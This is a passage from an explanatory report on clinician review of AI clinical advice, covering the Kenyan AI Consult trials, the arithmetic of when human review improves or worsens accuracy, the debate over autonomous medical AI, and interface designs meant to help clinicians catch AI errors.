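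Over-reliance cannot explain most of the 716 unjustified responses. Even if all 195 officers who followed the advice fully were wrong to do so, and all 82 cases of neutral or unsafe advice also ended in an unjustified response, there would still be 439 cases in which an officer departed from good advice without good reason. The true number is probably higher, because most of the officers who followed the advice fully were presumably right. This is strong evidence of under-reliance on the tool's most serious warnings, which officers could not dismiss without at least clicking on them.

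The 28.4% figure may not fairly reflect the officers' performance. Partial adherence was by far the most common response, and an officer who corrected a dose but left out a recommended test may have dealt with the main danger. Some officers may have had reasons they never typed, such as that the patient could not afford the test or had already left. The panel also read the AI's advice before judging the response to it, so the advice may have influenced the reviewers too.

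The sample includes only red alerts, so it can't be used to measure errors that the tool failed to flag. An officer who prescribes the wrong drug and sees a green tick may be less likely to check the decision again, but that visit would not be in the sample. To measure such omission errors, reviewers would need to check a sample of green visits without seeing the colour.

In Korom and colleagues' study of the same tool, physicians who could not see the AI's output found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the final check of the diagnosis was green, and a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where the final check of the treatment was green. After a red, the error rates were 46% for diagnosis and 68% for treatment, so the colours were informative, but a green was far from a guarantee that the plan was sound. The study can't show whether officers relaxed when they saw green, because these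 figures include visits where the tool ran silently and the officer saw no colours.

### What changed when managers pushed

Penda and OpenAI ran that earlier study in early 2025, with funding from OpenAI. It covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, and about half of the 106 clinicians had AI Consult. Physicians rated a sample of 5,666 records without knowing which group each visit belonged to. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult.

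At first, officers who could see the tool's red alerts ended 35% to 40% of visits with one unresolved, a similar rate to officers who could not see them. Penda then sped up the software, appointed a champion at each clinic, coached officers individually, and told them how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among officers who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the rest. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, too small to distinguish from chance, and 13% afterwards.

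The later trial added no incentives to follow the advice. This may help explain why officers so often did not follow good advice, although the two studies measured adherence differently.

Safety reports from the 2025 study describe two patients who died after the tool produced red alerts. One was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The alerts recommended giving oxygen and checking the child's breathing again, but nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts did not yet display reliably. The other was a young adult with chest pain in the comparison group, where the system ran hidden and the clinician could not see its alerts. Reviewers also found three cases in which the tool missed a problem, including a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

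### Why better decisions may not show up in patients

Neither study found a significant difference in patient outcomes. In the 2025 study's follow-up calls about a week later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the call, so this small difference is uncertain.

The simplest explanation is that most errors in primary care do no visible harm within two weeks. Judging by the figures in the 2025 study, raters saw a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, yet in the trial treatment failed in only about 2% of patients. A child with a cold who gets an unnecessary antibiotic will usually recover anyway. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*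 that many patients have conditions that clear up by themselves, so even meaningful improvements in reasoning may barely change outcomes.

If the tool prevented treatment errors in seven visits out of 100, and one in 50 of those errors would have led to treatment failure, it would avert 1.4 failures per 1,000 visits. That would matter to a chain with 400,000 visits a year, but it is far too small an effect for a trial of fewer than 10,000 patients to detect. Bilal Mateen, another of the trial's researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Some benefits would also come too late for the trial to measure, since treating high blood pressure prevents strokes over years.

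The ratings may exaggerate the improvement. Officers who work with an LLM may learn to write notes that pass its checks. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also graded the 2025 records, and its ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that officers may have improved most on whatever an LLM checks. The physicians' ratings were also an imperfect standard, since two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

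Outcomes that depend on patients' choices can also mislead. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate drugs sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Some patients probably went elsewhere to get an antibiotic that a careful officer had refused them.

### Advice that clinicians have to request

Advice can also go unused because the clinician never asks for it. The first version of AI Consult, which Penda introduced in February 2024, worked only when an officer pressed a button. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Officers tended to skip the tool when a case looked familiar. This is sensible if they are right, but a case can also look familiar to an officer who has confidently made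 the wrong diagnosis. Penda made the second version automatic partly for this reason.

Officers gave good reasons for discounting some of the advice. The tool recommended drugs that were not available in Kenya and mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. Still, 99.5% of their ratings of the tool were positive, so approval of a tool is a poor guide to whether people act on its advice.

Optional use also makes a tool's effect hard to measure. Suppose a general practice gets an AI stethoscope that checks for signs of heart failure, and its doctors use it mainly on patients they already suspect are ill. Those patients would be diagnosed with heart failure more often than other patients even if the device added nothing. If the doctors then stopped using it because it did not fit into ordinary appointments, the practice might diagnose no more heart failure than before, however accurate the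 device was.

### Following a decision from first plan to last

Field studies, unlike the pathology experiment, rarely record a clinician's first judgement, the AI's advice and the final decision for the same patient. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found that most used short-term measures of task performance. Of the 57 that measured trust, 41 did so by asking people about it. Relatively few studies examined whether clinicians relied on the AI when they should.

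The first version of AI Consult created such a record by accident, because officers typed a note, pressed a button for advice and then finished the note. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 of these visits from 2024. In 62% of them, the officer changed nothing in response to the advice.

The reviewers identified potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and 67 of the final notes (58%) reflected it at least in part. By contrast, useful advice reduced a risk in the officer's first note in 118 visits, while in 362 others the officer kept to a risky plan despite helpful guidance. Officers therefore acted on about a quarter of the useful warnings. (The paper's own figure is 22%, which also counts 58 visits where the guidance was not clearly helpful.)

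The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that clinicians are drawn to bad advice. The researchers re-examined the most serious cases and found that in most of them the AI had endorsed, or failed to correct, a mistake already in the officer's note. An officer could "adopt" such advice by leaving the plan unchanged, but had to change it to act on a useful warning. Both percentages could largely reflect officers keeping to their first decision. In absolute terms, ignored good advice was more than five times as common as adopted bad advice.

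*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner comparison, involving 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. For each of 660 patient visits, a health worker wrote a plan, read an LLM's feedback and revised the plan. A physician then examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment.

The LLM suggested nearly four changes per patient, and the health workers followed 34% of them. About half of the suggestions would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, and about a third would have moved it further away. The health workers followed roughly 37% of the first kind and 34% of the second, so they were barely better than chance at telling them apart. As in the vignette experiments, people struggled to separate good advice from bad, but here they rejected most of the advice of either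 kind.

The physician's plan is an imperfect standard, and another LLM did the sorting, but the results for laboratory tests were similar. The advice led health workers to add 27 tests for anaemia, one of which was positive. In one case the LLM advised a health worker to confirm that a malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

The Nigerian study also tested how well reviewers can judge care from notes alone, as the Kenyan panels had to. Physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement in the revised plans. For a selected group of 59 patients, academic doctors who read only the records clearly preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had met those patients did not. Abaluck and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the academics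 expected more benefit from the extra treatment. The academics had more training and may have been right about the long-term risk, but the physicians may have known that a patient was unlikely to keep taking the pills.

Neither study fully captures a clinician's judgement in ordinary care. The Nigerian health workers knew their plans would not affect anyone's treatment. The Kenyan officers' decisions did affect treatment, but the officers may have had plans in mind that they had not typed when they pressed the button.

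## When a reviewing clinician improves on the AI and when not

The health workers in Kano rejected most of the LLM's suggestions, both good and bad. How much that matters depends on how often the AI is right. A clinician who rejects a tenth of an AI's recommendations may be catching half of its mistakes if it errs in one case in five. But if it errs in one case in a hundred, at least nine in ten of those rejections must be wrong.

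### The arithmetic of review

Suppose an AI gives advice on a series of cases, each with one right answer. Let *q* be the share of cases in which the AI is right. Let *k* be the chance that the reviewing clinician keeps correct advice, and *c* the chance that the clinician replaces wrong advice with the right answer. Under-reliance lowers *k*, and over-reliance lowers *c*.

The final decision is right if the AI was right and the clinician left its advice alone, or if the AI was wrong and the clinician corrected it. So

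accuracy with review = *qk* + (1 − *q*)*c*.

Without review the accuracy would be *q*. Review therefore helps only if (1 − *q*)*c*, the share of cases in which the clinician corrects an error, is larger than *q*(1 − *k*), the share in which the clinician introduces one. Dividing both by 1 − *q* gives the condition

*c* > *q*(1 − *k*) / (1 − *q*).

Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases and a clinician accepts 95% of its correct advice. In 1,000 cases, the clinician rejects 45 of the 900 correct recommendations, and so must correct at least 45 of the 100 wrong ones to break even. If the AI is right in 99% of cases, the same clinician rejects about 50 correct recommendations and has only ten errors to correct. Even correcting all ten would result in about 40 more wrong decisions than using the AI alone.

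The table gives the share of the AI's errors that a clinician must correct to break even.

| AI's accuracy | Clinician keeps 95% of correct advice | Clinician keeps 99% | Clinician keeps 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 45% | 9% | 0.9% |
| 95% | 95% | 19% | 1.9% |
| 99% | Impossible | 99% | 9.9% |
| 99.9% | Impossible | Impossible | 99.9% |

As the AI becomes more accurate, a reviewer's ability to leave correct recommendations alone matters more than their ability to spot errors. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a clinician who wrongly overrides one in 20 of its correct recommendations must fix nearly all of its errors to improve on it. A clinician who wrongly overrides only one in 100 can improve on it by fixing one error in five.

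The condition can also be written as a ceiling on the AI's accuracy, *q* < *c* / (*c* + 1 − *k*), above which review makes accuracy worse. The nurses and physicians in Choudhury and colleagues' vignette study rejected half of the wrong recommendations and kept about 84% of the right ones. If every rejection of wrong advice led to the right answer, a generous assumption, their ceiling would be about 75%. The AI in that study was far less accurate than that, so their review helped. If they reviewed an AI that was right in 90% of cases in the same way, accuracy would fall to about 80%.

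Clinicians would probably accept more of a more reliable AI's advice, though, whether right or wrong, which would raise *k* and lower *c*. The formula gives the result of a clinician's habits but cannot predict the habits themselves.

A hospital can apply the condition without estimating any of the three quantities. Clinicians can correct or spoil a recommendation only by overriding it, so an auditor who can establish the right answers needs to count only how many overrides turned a wrong decision into a right one and how many did the reverse. If the harmful overrides outnumber the helpful ones, the AI would have been more accurate alone.

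### Errors of unequal weight

Accuracy treats every error alike, and patients don't. Let *H* be the average harm of the errors a clinician corrects and *h* the average harm of the errors a clinician introduces. Review reduces total harm if

*H* / *h* > *q*(1 − *k*) / ((1 − *q*)*c*).

Suppose the AI is right in 99% of cases, and the clinician accepts 95% of its correct advice and corrects half of its errors. Over 10,000 cases, review removes 50 errors and adds 495, and accuracy falls from 99% to about 94.6%. Review is still worth having if the errors it removes are, on average, more than about ten times as harmful as those it adds.

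For prescription renewals that is quite possible. The 50 errors might be renewals of a drug that interacts dangerously with a new one, and most of the 495 might be needless one-day delays while someone phones the patient. Few patients would then want to give up the review. But a doctor can also cause serious harm by overriding good advice, for instance by withholding a blood thinner from someone with an irregular heartbeat who then has a stroke. The errors that review adds there could be as bad as the ones it removes, and no benefit would make up for the lost accuracy.

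How much harm review prevents depends largely on which errors clinicians notice. They may notice a tenfold overdose but miss a slightly unsuitable antibiotic, and in that case even a low correction rate would prevent a lot of harm. Review prevents little if most of the corrections are trivial, however many there are. Any benefit also has to be weighed against the time review takes, which clinicians could have spent on other patients.

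### People, AI, and the two together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the broadest test of how human review works. It pooled 106 experiments from medicine and other fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and people working with AI. The paper reports each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores (the standard deviation), so a *g* of 0.5 means a gap of half a standard deviation.

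People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Two tasks from a single research group make the pattern easier to see.

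| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so the whole difference between 69% and 90% comes from how people treated its advice. If they kept 90% of the correct advice in both tasks, they corrected about 12% of the AI's errors on the hotel reviews and 90% on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

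That is a plausible reading, and it should worry anyone who relies on a junior doctor to supervise a strong AI. But results varied widely between experiments, and many of the participants were students or paid online workers with no expertise. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), at least 20 of the 106 experiments were in medicine. The comparison is also demanding, because the researchers could see afterwards whether the person or the AI had done better, while a clinic has to know in advance.

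The participants had little chance to learn when the AI was likely to fail. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study consisted of one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, people working with AI did slightly better than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = 0.12). Without feedback, they did slightly worse (*g* = −0.17), though neither figure clearly differs from zero.

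The contrast was larger where the AI explained its answers. In those studies, *g* was 0.30 when participants also got feedback and −0.31 when they did not. Explanations may help only people who can find out whether such explanations tend to be right. But no experiment in the collection gave feedback to only some participants, so other differences between the studies may explain the contrast. Feedback did not visibly help Choudhury and colleagues' participants.

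Medical Economics also reports on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone and no better than the stronger of the two. This result is milder than the meta-analysis's, because finding no improvement is not evidence of harm. If a clinician's review leaves accuracy roughly unchanged, its value depends on whether the errors it removes are worse than the ones it adds, which few of these studies measured.

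### How good the AI is alone

If the outcome depends on who is better at the task, it matters how physicians compare with current AI. AI matched or outperformed physicians in two studies published in *Nature* in June 2026.

MIRA, developed by researchers in Dresden and Heidelberg, is an LLM-based agent that works inside a simulated hospital record system. It can question the patient, order tests, read the results, prescribe and admit. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* reports that the researchers rebuilt more than 500 real emergency cases from a public American dataset and had another AI play each patient, using only what the record contained. Physicians worked through 311 of the cases in the same simulation. MIRA reached the recorded diagnosis in 87.8% of those 311 cases, compared with 78.1% for four experienced specialists and 71.1% for a mixed group of specialists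 and junior doctors. Specialists who reviewed the recommendations without knowing whose they were found no dangerous drug interactions.

MIRA had some advantages over the doctors it was compared with. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield points out that it ordered about twice as many blood tests as they did, and the extra information could by itself explain some of its lead. The public dataset may also have been in the underlying models' training data. The doctors worked in German emergency departments, while the cases were American.

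MIRA's accuracy varied by disease, from 98.6% for appendicitis to 72.4% for pneumonia. If a reviewing clinician spoiled one correct diagnosis in 20, correcting every one of MIRA's errors would not make up the loss for appendicitis, but correcting about 13% of them would for pneumonia. A reviewer can't apply these figures directly, because they are grouped by the patient's true disease, which nobody knows at the time. The hospital would need to know how often MIRA is right when it proposes appendicitis. Still, a single system can easily be too accurate for review to help in one part of its work and not in another.

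The *Nature* study of AMIE, Google's medical LLM system, covered treatment over several visits. AMIE and 21 primary care physicians each handled 100 cases by text chat with actors, and specialists graded their plans against British clinical guidance without knowing who had written them. The specialists judged AMIE's overall plan for the first visit appropriate in 95% of cases and the physicians' in 72%. Julie Jacko of the University of Edinburgh, quoted in The Decoder, thought many of AMIE's advantages came more from precise and complete plans than from clear differences in clinical correctness. A system that writes long, orderly plans will do well in such a comparison, while physicians may not type out everything they have in mind.

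AMIE's lead over physicians narrowed in a study with real patients. In *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026), 100 adults chatted with AMIE before an urgent appointment while a physician watched on video and could step in, though none had to. Evaluators who did not know which plans and diagnoses were AMIE's rated them about as highly overall as the physicians', but found the physicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases and ranked it first in 56%.

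The comparison was uneven because the physicians could examine the patient and read the medical record, while AMIE could do neither. The physicians had also received AMIE's summary of the conversation, so they were not working without AI. But if a clinic treated AMIE's top diagnosis as its decision, a clinician who kept 95% of the correct diagnoses would need to correct only about 6% of the errors to improve on it.

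Newer models have since overtaken the ones that all of these systems ran on. When Google's researchers moved AMIE's specialised components onto a more recent general model, AMIE lost most of its advantage over that model used alone, which suggests that ordinary LLMs are catching up with systems built for medicine. Accuracy is therefore probably higher with current models than these studies measured, but probably lower in an ordinary clinic, where cases are not presented in tidy records or by cooperative actors.

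Neither *Nature* study shows what a reviewing clinician would have added. TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) presents the system as a physician's co-pilot, but the physicians in the experiment competed against MIRA and never checked its work. The studies estimate *q* and how well doctors do by themselves, but not *k* or *c*.

### The argument that review will soon make care worse

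In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, his research fellow Abe Baker-Butler, the entrepreneur Neal Khosla and his father, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla. They argue that LLMs already rival or outperform physicians at taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing in line with guidelines and managing chronic disease. They also argue that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people using AI, so a human who checks its work will tend to make it worse. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and physicians lose skills through using it. They conclude that autonomous AI will likely be ready for "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reported this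 forecast alongside the American Medical Association's insistence that physicians stay in the loop.

Two of the four could profit if regulators and insurers came to accept care without a clinician. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Prasad, an oncologist who thinks the essay's central claim is quite possible, replies that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend. He may be right, but that is a reason to read all of those essays carefully, and this one's conclusion depends on judgements about which studies to count.

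For example, epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that the essay dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. That objection is fair, but it applies equally to the meta-analysis behind the essay's main claim, whose experiments had all appeared by June 2023. Their age may matter less because they study human behaviour, which changes more slowly than software. But most of them showed people a prediction or a label, and a physician who reads an LLM's account of a whole case may catch more errors or be misled more often.

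In an interview with Southwick, published as *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel argued that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it are more likely to introduce an error than to find one. As the table above shows, such an AI makes ten errors in 10,000 cases, and a doctor who overrode one correct decision in 100 would add about 100 more. But the systems in the studies that the essay cites were much less accurate. OpenAI's o3 model, for instance, ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. A group of internists scored only 15.9% on a subset of those cases, but o3's first choice was still wrong in 40% of the full set. It is unclear whether doctors who score 15.9% on their own could correct many of those errors.

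### Why doctors override good advice

Emanuel and his co-authors blame much of the damage on algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust and override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate than one's own judgement. About three quarters of studies on the subject have found it, according to Medical Economics, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. Algorithm aversion lowers *k* in the formula, the quantity that matters most when the AI is good.

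Attempts to reduce over-reliance can lower *k* further. Suppose a course that teaches doctors to be sceptical raises the share of AI errors they correct from 40% to 60%, but lowers the share of correct advice they keep from 97% to 93%. If the AI is right in 70% of cases, the course raises the doctors' accuracy from about 80% to 83%. If the AI is right in 90% of cases, the course lowers their accuracy from about 91% to just under 90%, slightly worse than the AI alone. Training that helped a hospital's staff use last year's software could therefore make them less accurate once the software improves.

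In the most quoted medical example, GPT-4 alone reached a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, and physicians using GPT-4 reached 76%. The gap could be due to algorithm aversion or to how the physicians used the chatbot. A physician who consults a chatbot decides what to ask it, and epocrates describes the exchange of information between model and user as a known point of failure. Some of the physicians may never have seen the answer GPT-4 gave when it had the whole case, rather than seeing it and overriding it. Better software could fix that without removing the physician.

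A study of 461 real visits comes closer to the situation in dispute. The AI interviewed each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment, and a physician with access to the recommendations then saw the patient and decided. Judges rated the AI's recommendations higher than the physicians'. In Wachter (2026), *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Emanuel and Baker-Butler use this study to answer Robert Wachter. Wachter, a physician, had accepted that AI often does better with "a curated set of facts" but doubted that it could gather those facts itself.

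This study is the best evidence on their side, since the patients were real and the physicians had the final say. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* lists its limits. The visits were virtual and for simple complaints, mainly respiratory and urinary, and the AI made no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low. The judges were not blinded, and some physicians, like some of the Kenyan officers, may have had reasons they never recorded.

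Wachter's evidence also has a weakness. He cited an Oxford experiment in which laypeople who described a case to an AI got much worse diagnoses than the AI reached from the written case. Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the participants were relaying someone else's symptoms. They say a person with the worst headache of their life would not call it a "bad headache". They may be right, but real patients do leave things out, and only a trial with real patients can show how often an AI would detect the omissions.

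The JAMA essay makes an exception for radiology because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists. Topol (2026), in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, describes a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women in which radiologists with AI found about 30% more breast cancers than radiologists without it. This is strong evidence for giving radiologists AI, but it doesn't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI, since no group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone.

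### Better scores and better health

Even a clear win for AI in these comparisons would not show that patients fare better. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji draws a parallel with quality improvement in hospitals. For decades, hospitals measured processes, such as whether a doctor ordered the recommended test, in the belief that better processes meant healthier patients. Some measures were associated with better outcomes, but hospitals widely adopted others on weak evidence. Ranji sees the same risk in studies, mostly with simulated patients, that score an AI on its questions, its choice of tests or its adherence to guidelines. He cites the Kenyan trial, in which the tool improved notes and treatment plans but did not reduce the rate of treatment failure.

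This objection is strongest where the scoring favors what the AI tends to recommend. If judges grade plans against a guideline, a doctor who departs from it because the patient is frail or can't afford the drug loses a point, and the formula treats this sensible override as if the doctor had spoiled a good recommendation. The true *k* would then be higher than the measured one. But Ranji's argument does not show that review helps. Clinicians were in charge throughout the Kenyan trial, so it can't show how the AI would have done alone, and their frequent rejection of good advice may be one reason outcomes did not improve.

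A few results concern patients' health directly. In a 2023 randomised trial described in Medical Economics, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Insulin adjustment suits an AI unusually well because a blood sugar reading soon shows whether the last dose was right, while most of primary care offers no such signal.

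Emanuel accepts that too few studies have taken place in real clinics, and attributes this to liability, regulatory and payment rules that make it hard to run an AI without a clinician. Regulators are reluctant to allow autonomous care without evidence, but researchers cannot easily collect that evidence until such care is allowed. Supervised trials can provide some of it. Google has begun a nationwide study of AI in virtual care, according to *New research shows how AMIE, our medical AI, could help manage health conditions* (Schaekermann, 2026).

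### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

An AI that is right in 90% of cases overall is rarely that accurate in every kind of case, yet both sides of the JAMA dispute tend to treat review as all or nothing. Suppose an AI handles 1,000 patients and is right in 97% of the 800 clear cases but only 62% of the 200 doubtful ones. Suppose also that, in both groups, a clinician keeps 95% of the AI's correct advice and corrects half of its errors.

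| | Right decisions in 800 clear cases | Right decisions in 200 doubtful cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 776 | 124 | 900 |
| Review of every case | 749 | 156 | 905 |
| Review of doubtful cases only | 776 | 156 | 932 |

Having the clinician review every patient adds only five correct decisions, because the improvements in doubtful cases barely outweigh the errors the clinician introduces in clear ones. Reviewing only the doubtful cases adds 32 correct decisions and requires a fifth as many appointments.

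Researchers have hardly tested this plan. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected divided the work between people and AI in advance, and the combined result was positive but far too uncertain to rely on (*g* = 0.22, 95% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.87). The plan also requires the AI, or whoever sets its limits, to recognise a doubtful case. The system in the 461-visit study did something similar when it withheld a recommendation in a fifth of cases, but an AI can be confidently wrong. In the example, 24 errors remain among the clear cases, which no clinician reviews. Reviewing those cases would catch 12 of the errors but introduce about 39 new ones, so it would reduce harm only if the 12 were, on average, more than three times as serious as the 39.

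## Designs meant to make clinical review catch more errors

Sending clinicians fewer cases is one way to make their review more effective, but most designers have tried to improve the review of each case instead. Teaching physicians about AI did not prevent over-reliance in Qazi's 2025 trial, so the designs described here change what the software shows, when it shows it, or who does each part of the work.

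A remedy has to make clinicians correct more wrong advice without making them reject too much right advice. By the review formula, if the AI is right in 90% of cases, rejecting one more percentage point of the right advice cancels out correcting nine more percentage points of the wrong advice. A remedy that does well in a trial with many planted errors can therefore do harm in a clinic where errors are rare.

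### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing makes clinicians commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's, which is meant to reduce anchoring on the AI's answer. A doctor who has already written "normal" can compare that with the AI's "abnormal", and should be more likely to notice when the AI is wrong.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with an AI whose accuracy gradually fell. Their 48 German-speaking participants each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers call the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors. They told the participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then set its verdicts by hand. These were right for nine of the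 first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

Half of the participants saw the AI's verdict before they heard the recording. The other half listened, gave their own verdict, and then saw the AI's and could change their minds.

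Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so accuracy there is the share of its verdicts that people rejected. Those who saw the AI's verdict first followed about 35% of its wrong verdicts, while those who judged first followed about 48%, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. With 24 people in each group and widely scattered scores, a gap of that size in one block could be chance, but the result makes a benefit from judging first unlikely.

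The initial verdicts of people who judged first stayed equally accurate across all four blocks, and from the second block onwards they were more accurate than participants' verdicts after seeing the AI's advice. So people gave up correct judgements they had already entered. Their confidence in their initial verdicts also fell, although those verdicts were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who kept disagreeing with a supposedly 96% accurate system began to doubt themselves before they doubted the system.

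Only six of the 48 participants mentioned the decline unprompted, three in each group. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said it had become less reliable.

Participants also rejected good advice. In the first block, the AI was right nine times out of ten but participants averaged 81%, so they must have rejected between about 10% and 21% of its correct verdicts. They would have done better in that block by accepting all of the AI's advice.

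A real system would rarely go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases, and a slower decline would probably be harder to spot. But participants had only the recording and the patient's age and sex, whereas a doctor who can examine the patient has other ways to discover that the AI is wrong. The trial is too small and artificial to rule out cognitive forcing in every setting, but it undermines the assumption that clinicians who have formed an independent view will defend it.

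### Traffic lights

Clinicians could use their time better if they knew which recommendations to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of a signal meant to show them. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians worked through six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the vignettes contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, next to each recommendation, a numerical rating and a coloured light.

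According to the trial's registration, reproduced on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the software chooses the light's colour by averaging three LLMs' ratings of their confidence in the recommendation. The three are Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 also supplied the advice. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on the tests, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only if all three models are completely confident.

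Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best result so far for a remedy tested against planted errors in LLM advice. But the score covers all six vignettes, including the three with sound advice. If the whole gain came from the three flawed vignettes, physicians did about 15 points better on those. If the lights also made them doubt some sound recommendations, they gained more than 15 points on the flawed vignettes but did worse on the others. The physicians saw the lights and the plain accuracy figure together, so the figure may account for some of the gain.

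The planted errors probably made the lights look more useful than they would be in a clinic. The researchers wrote these errors into the advice, so none of the three models had made them, and each could detect advice that differed from what it would have produced. In ordinary use the wrong advice would be ChatGPT's own, and a model often rates its own wrong diagnosis highly.

Averaging in the other two models helps only if they err on different cases from ChatGPT. Suppose each of the three models is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. If their errors are independent, the other two will both be wrong in only about one of the 100 cases ChatGPT gets wrong. But suppose half of ChatGPT's errors have a cause that all three models share, such as an outdated statement repeated across medical websites or a misleading detail in the patient's notes. In those 50 cases, all three might rate the same wrong diagnosis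 at about 95%, so the average would also be about 95%. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%, the light would be orange, as it is for most good advice. A physician who has learned to rely on the light might check those 50 cases less carefully than before.

The light can also turn red on good advice, and this problem matters more as the AI improves. Suppose the light turns red for 70% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. In the trial, where half of the advice was wrong, seven out of eight red lights would have been justified. In a clinic where 10% of the advice is wrong, 1,000 recommendations would produce 70 justified red lights and 90 unjustified ones. Physicians who heeded every red light would often doubt good advice, and those who noticed this might start ignoring the lights.

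### Showing the reasons

If the AI explains its advice, a clinician may be able to recognise a bad conclusion from the bad reasons given for it. Regulatory guidance had already called for explanations for this reason when Jabbour and colleagues tested them in a 2023 JAMA study.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study in which clinicians in 13 US states read vignettes about patients with respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Their accuracy was 73% without AI. It rose to 75.9% with a sound AI model and to 77.4% when the model also gave an image-based explanation. With a deliberately biased model, it fell to 61.7%, or 63.9% with the explanation. The explanation recovered about two of the 11 points lost, a difference that was not statistically significant. Two thirds of the clinicians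 had not known that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics.

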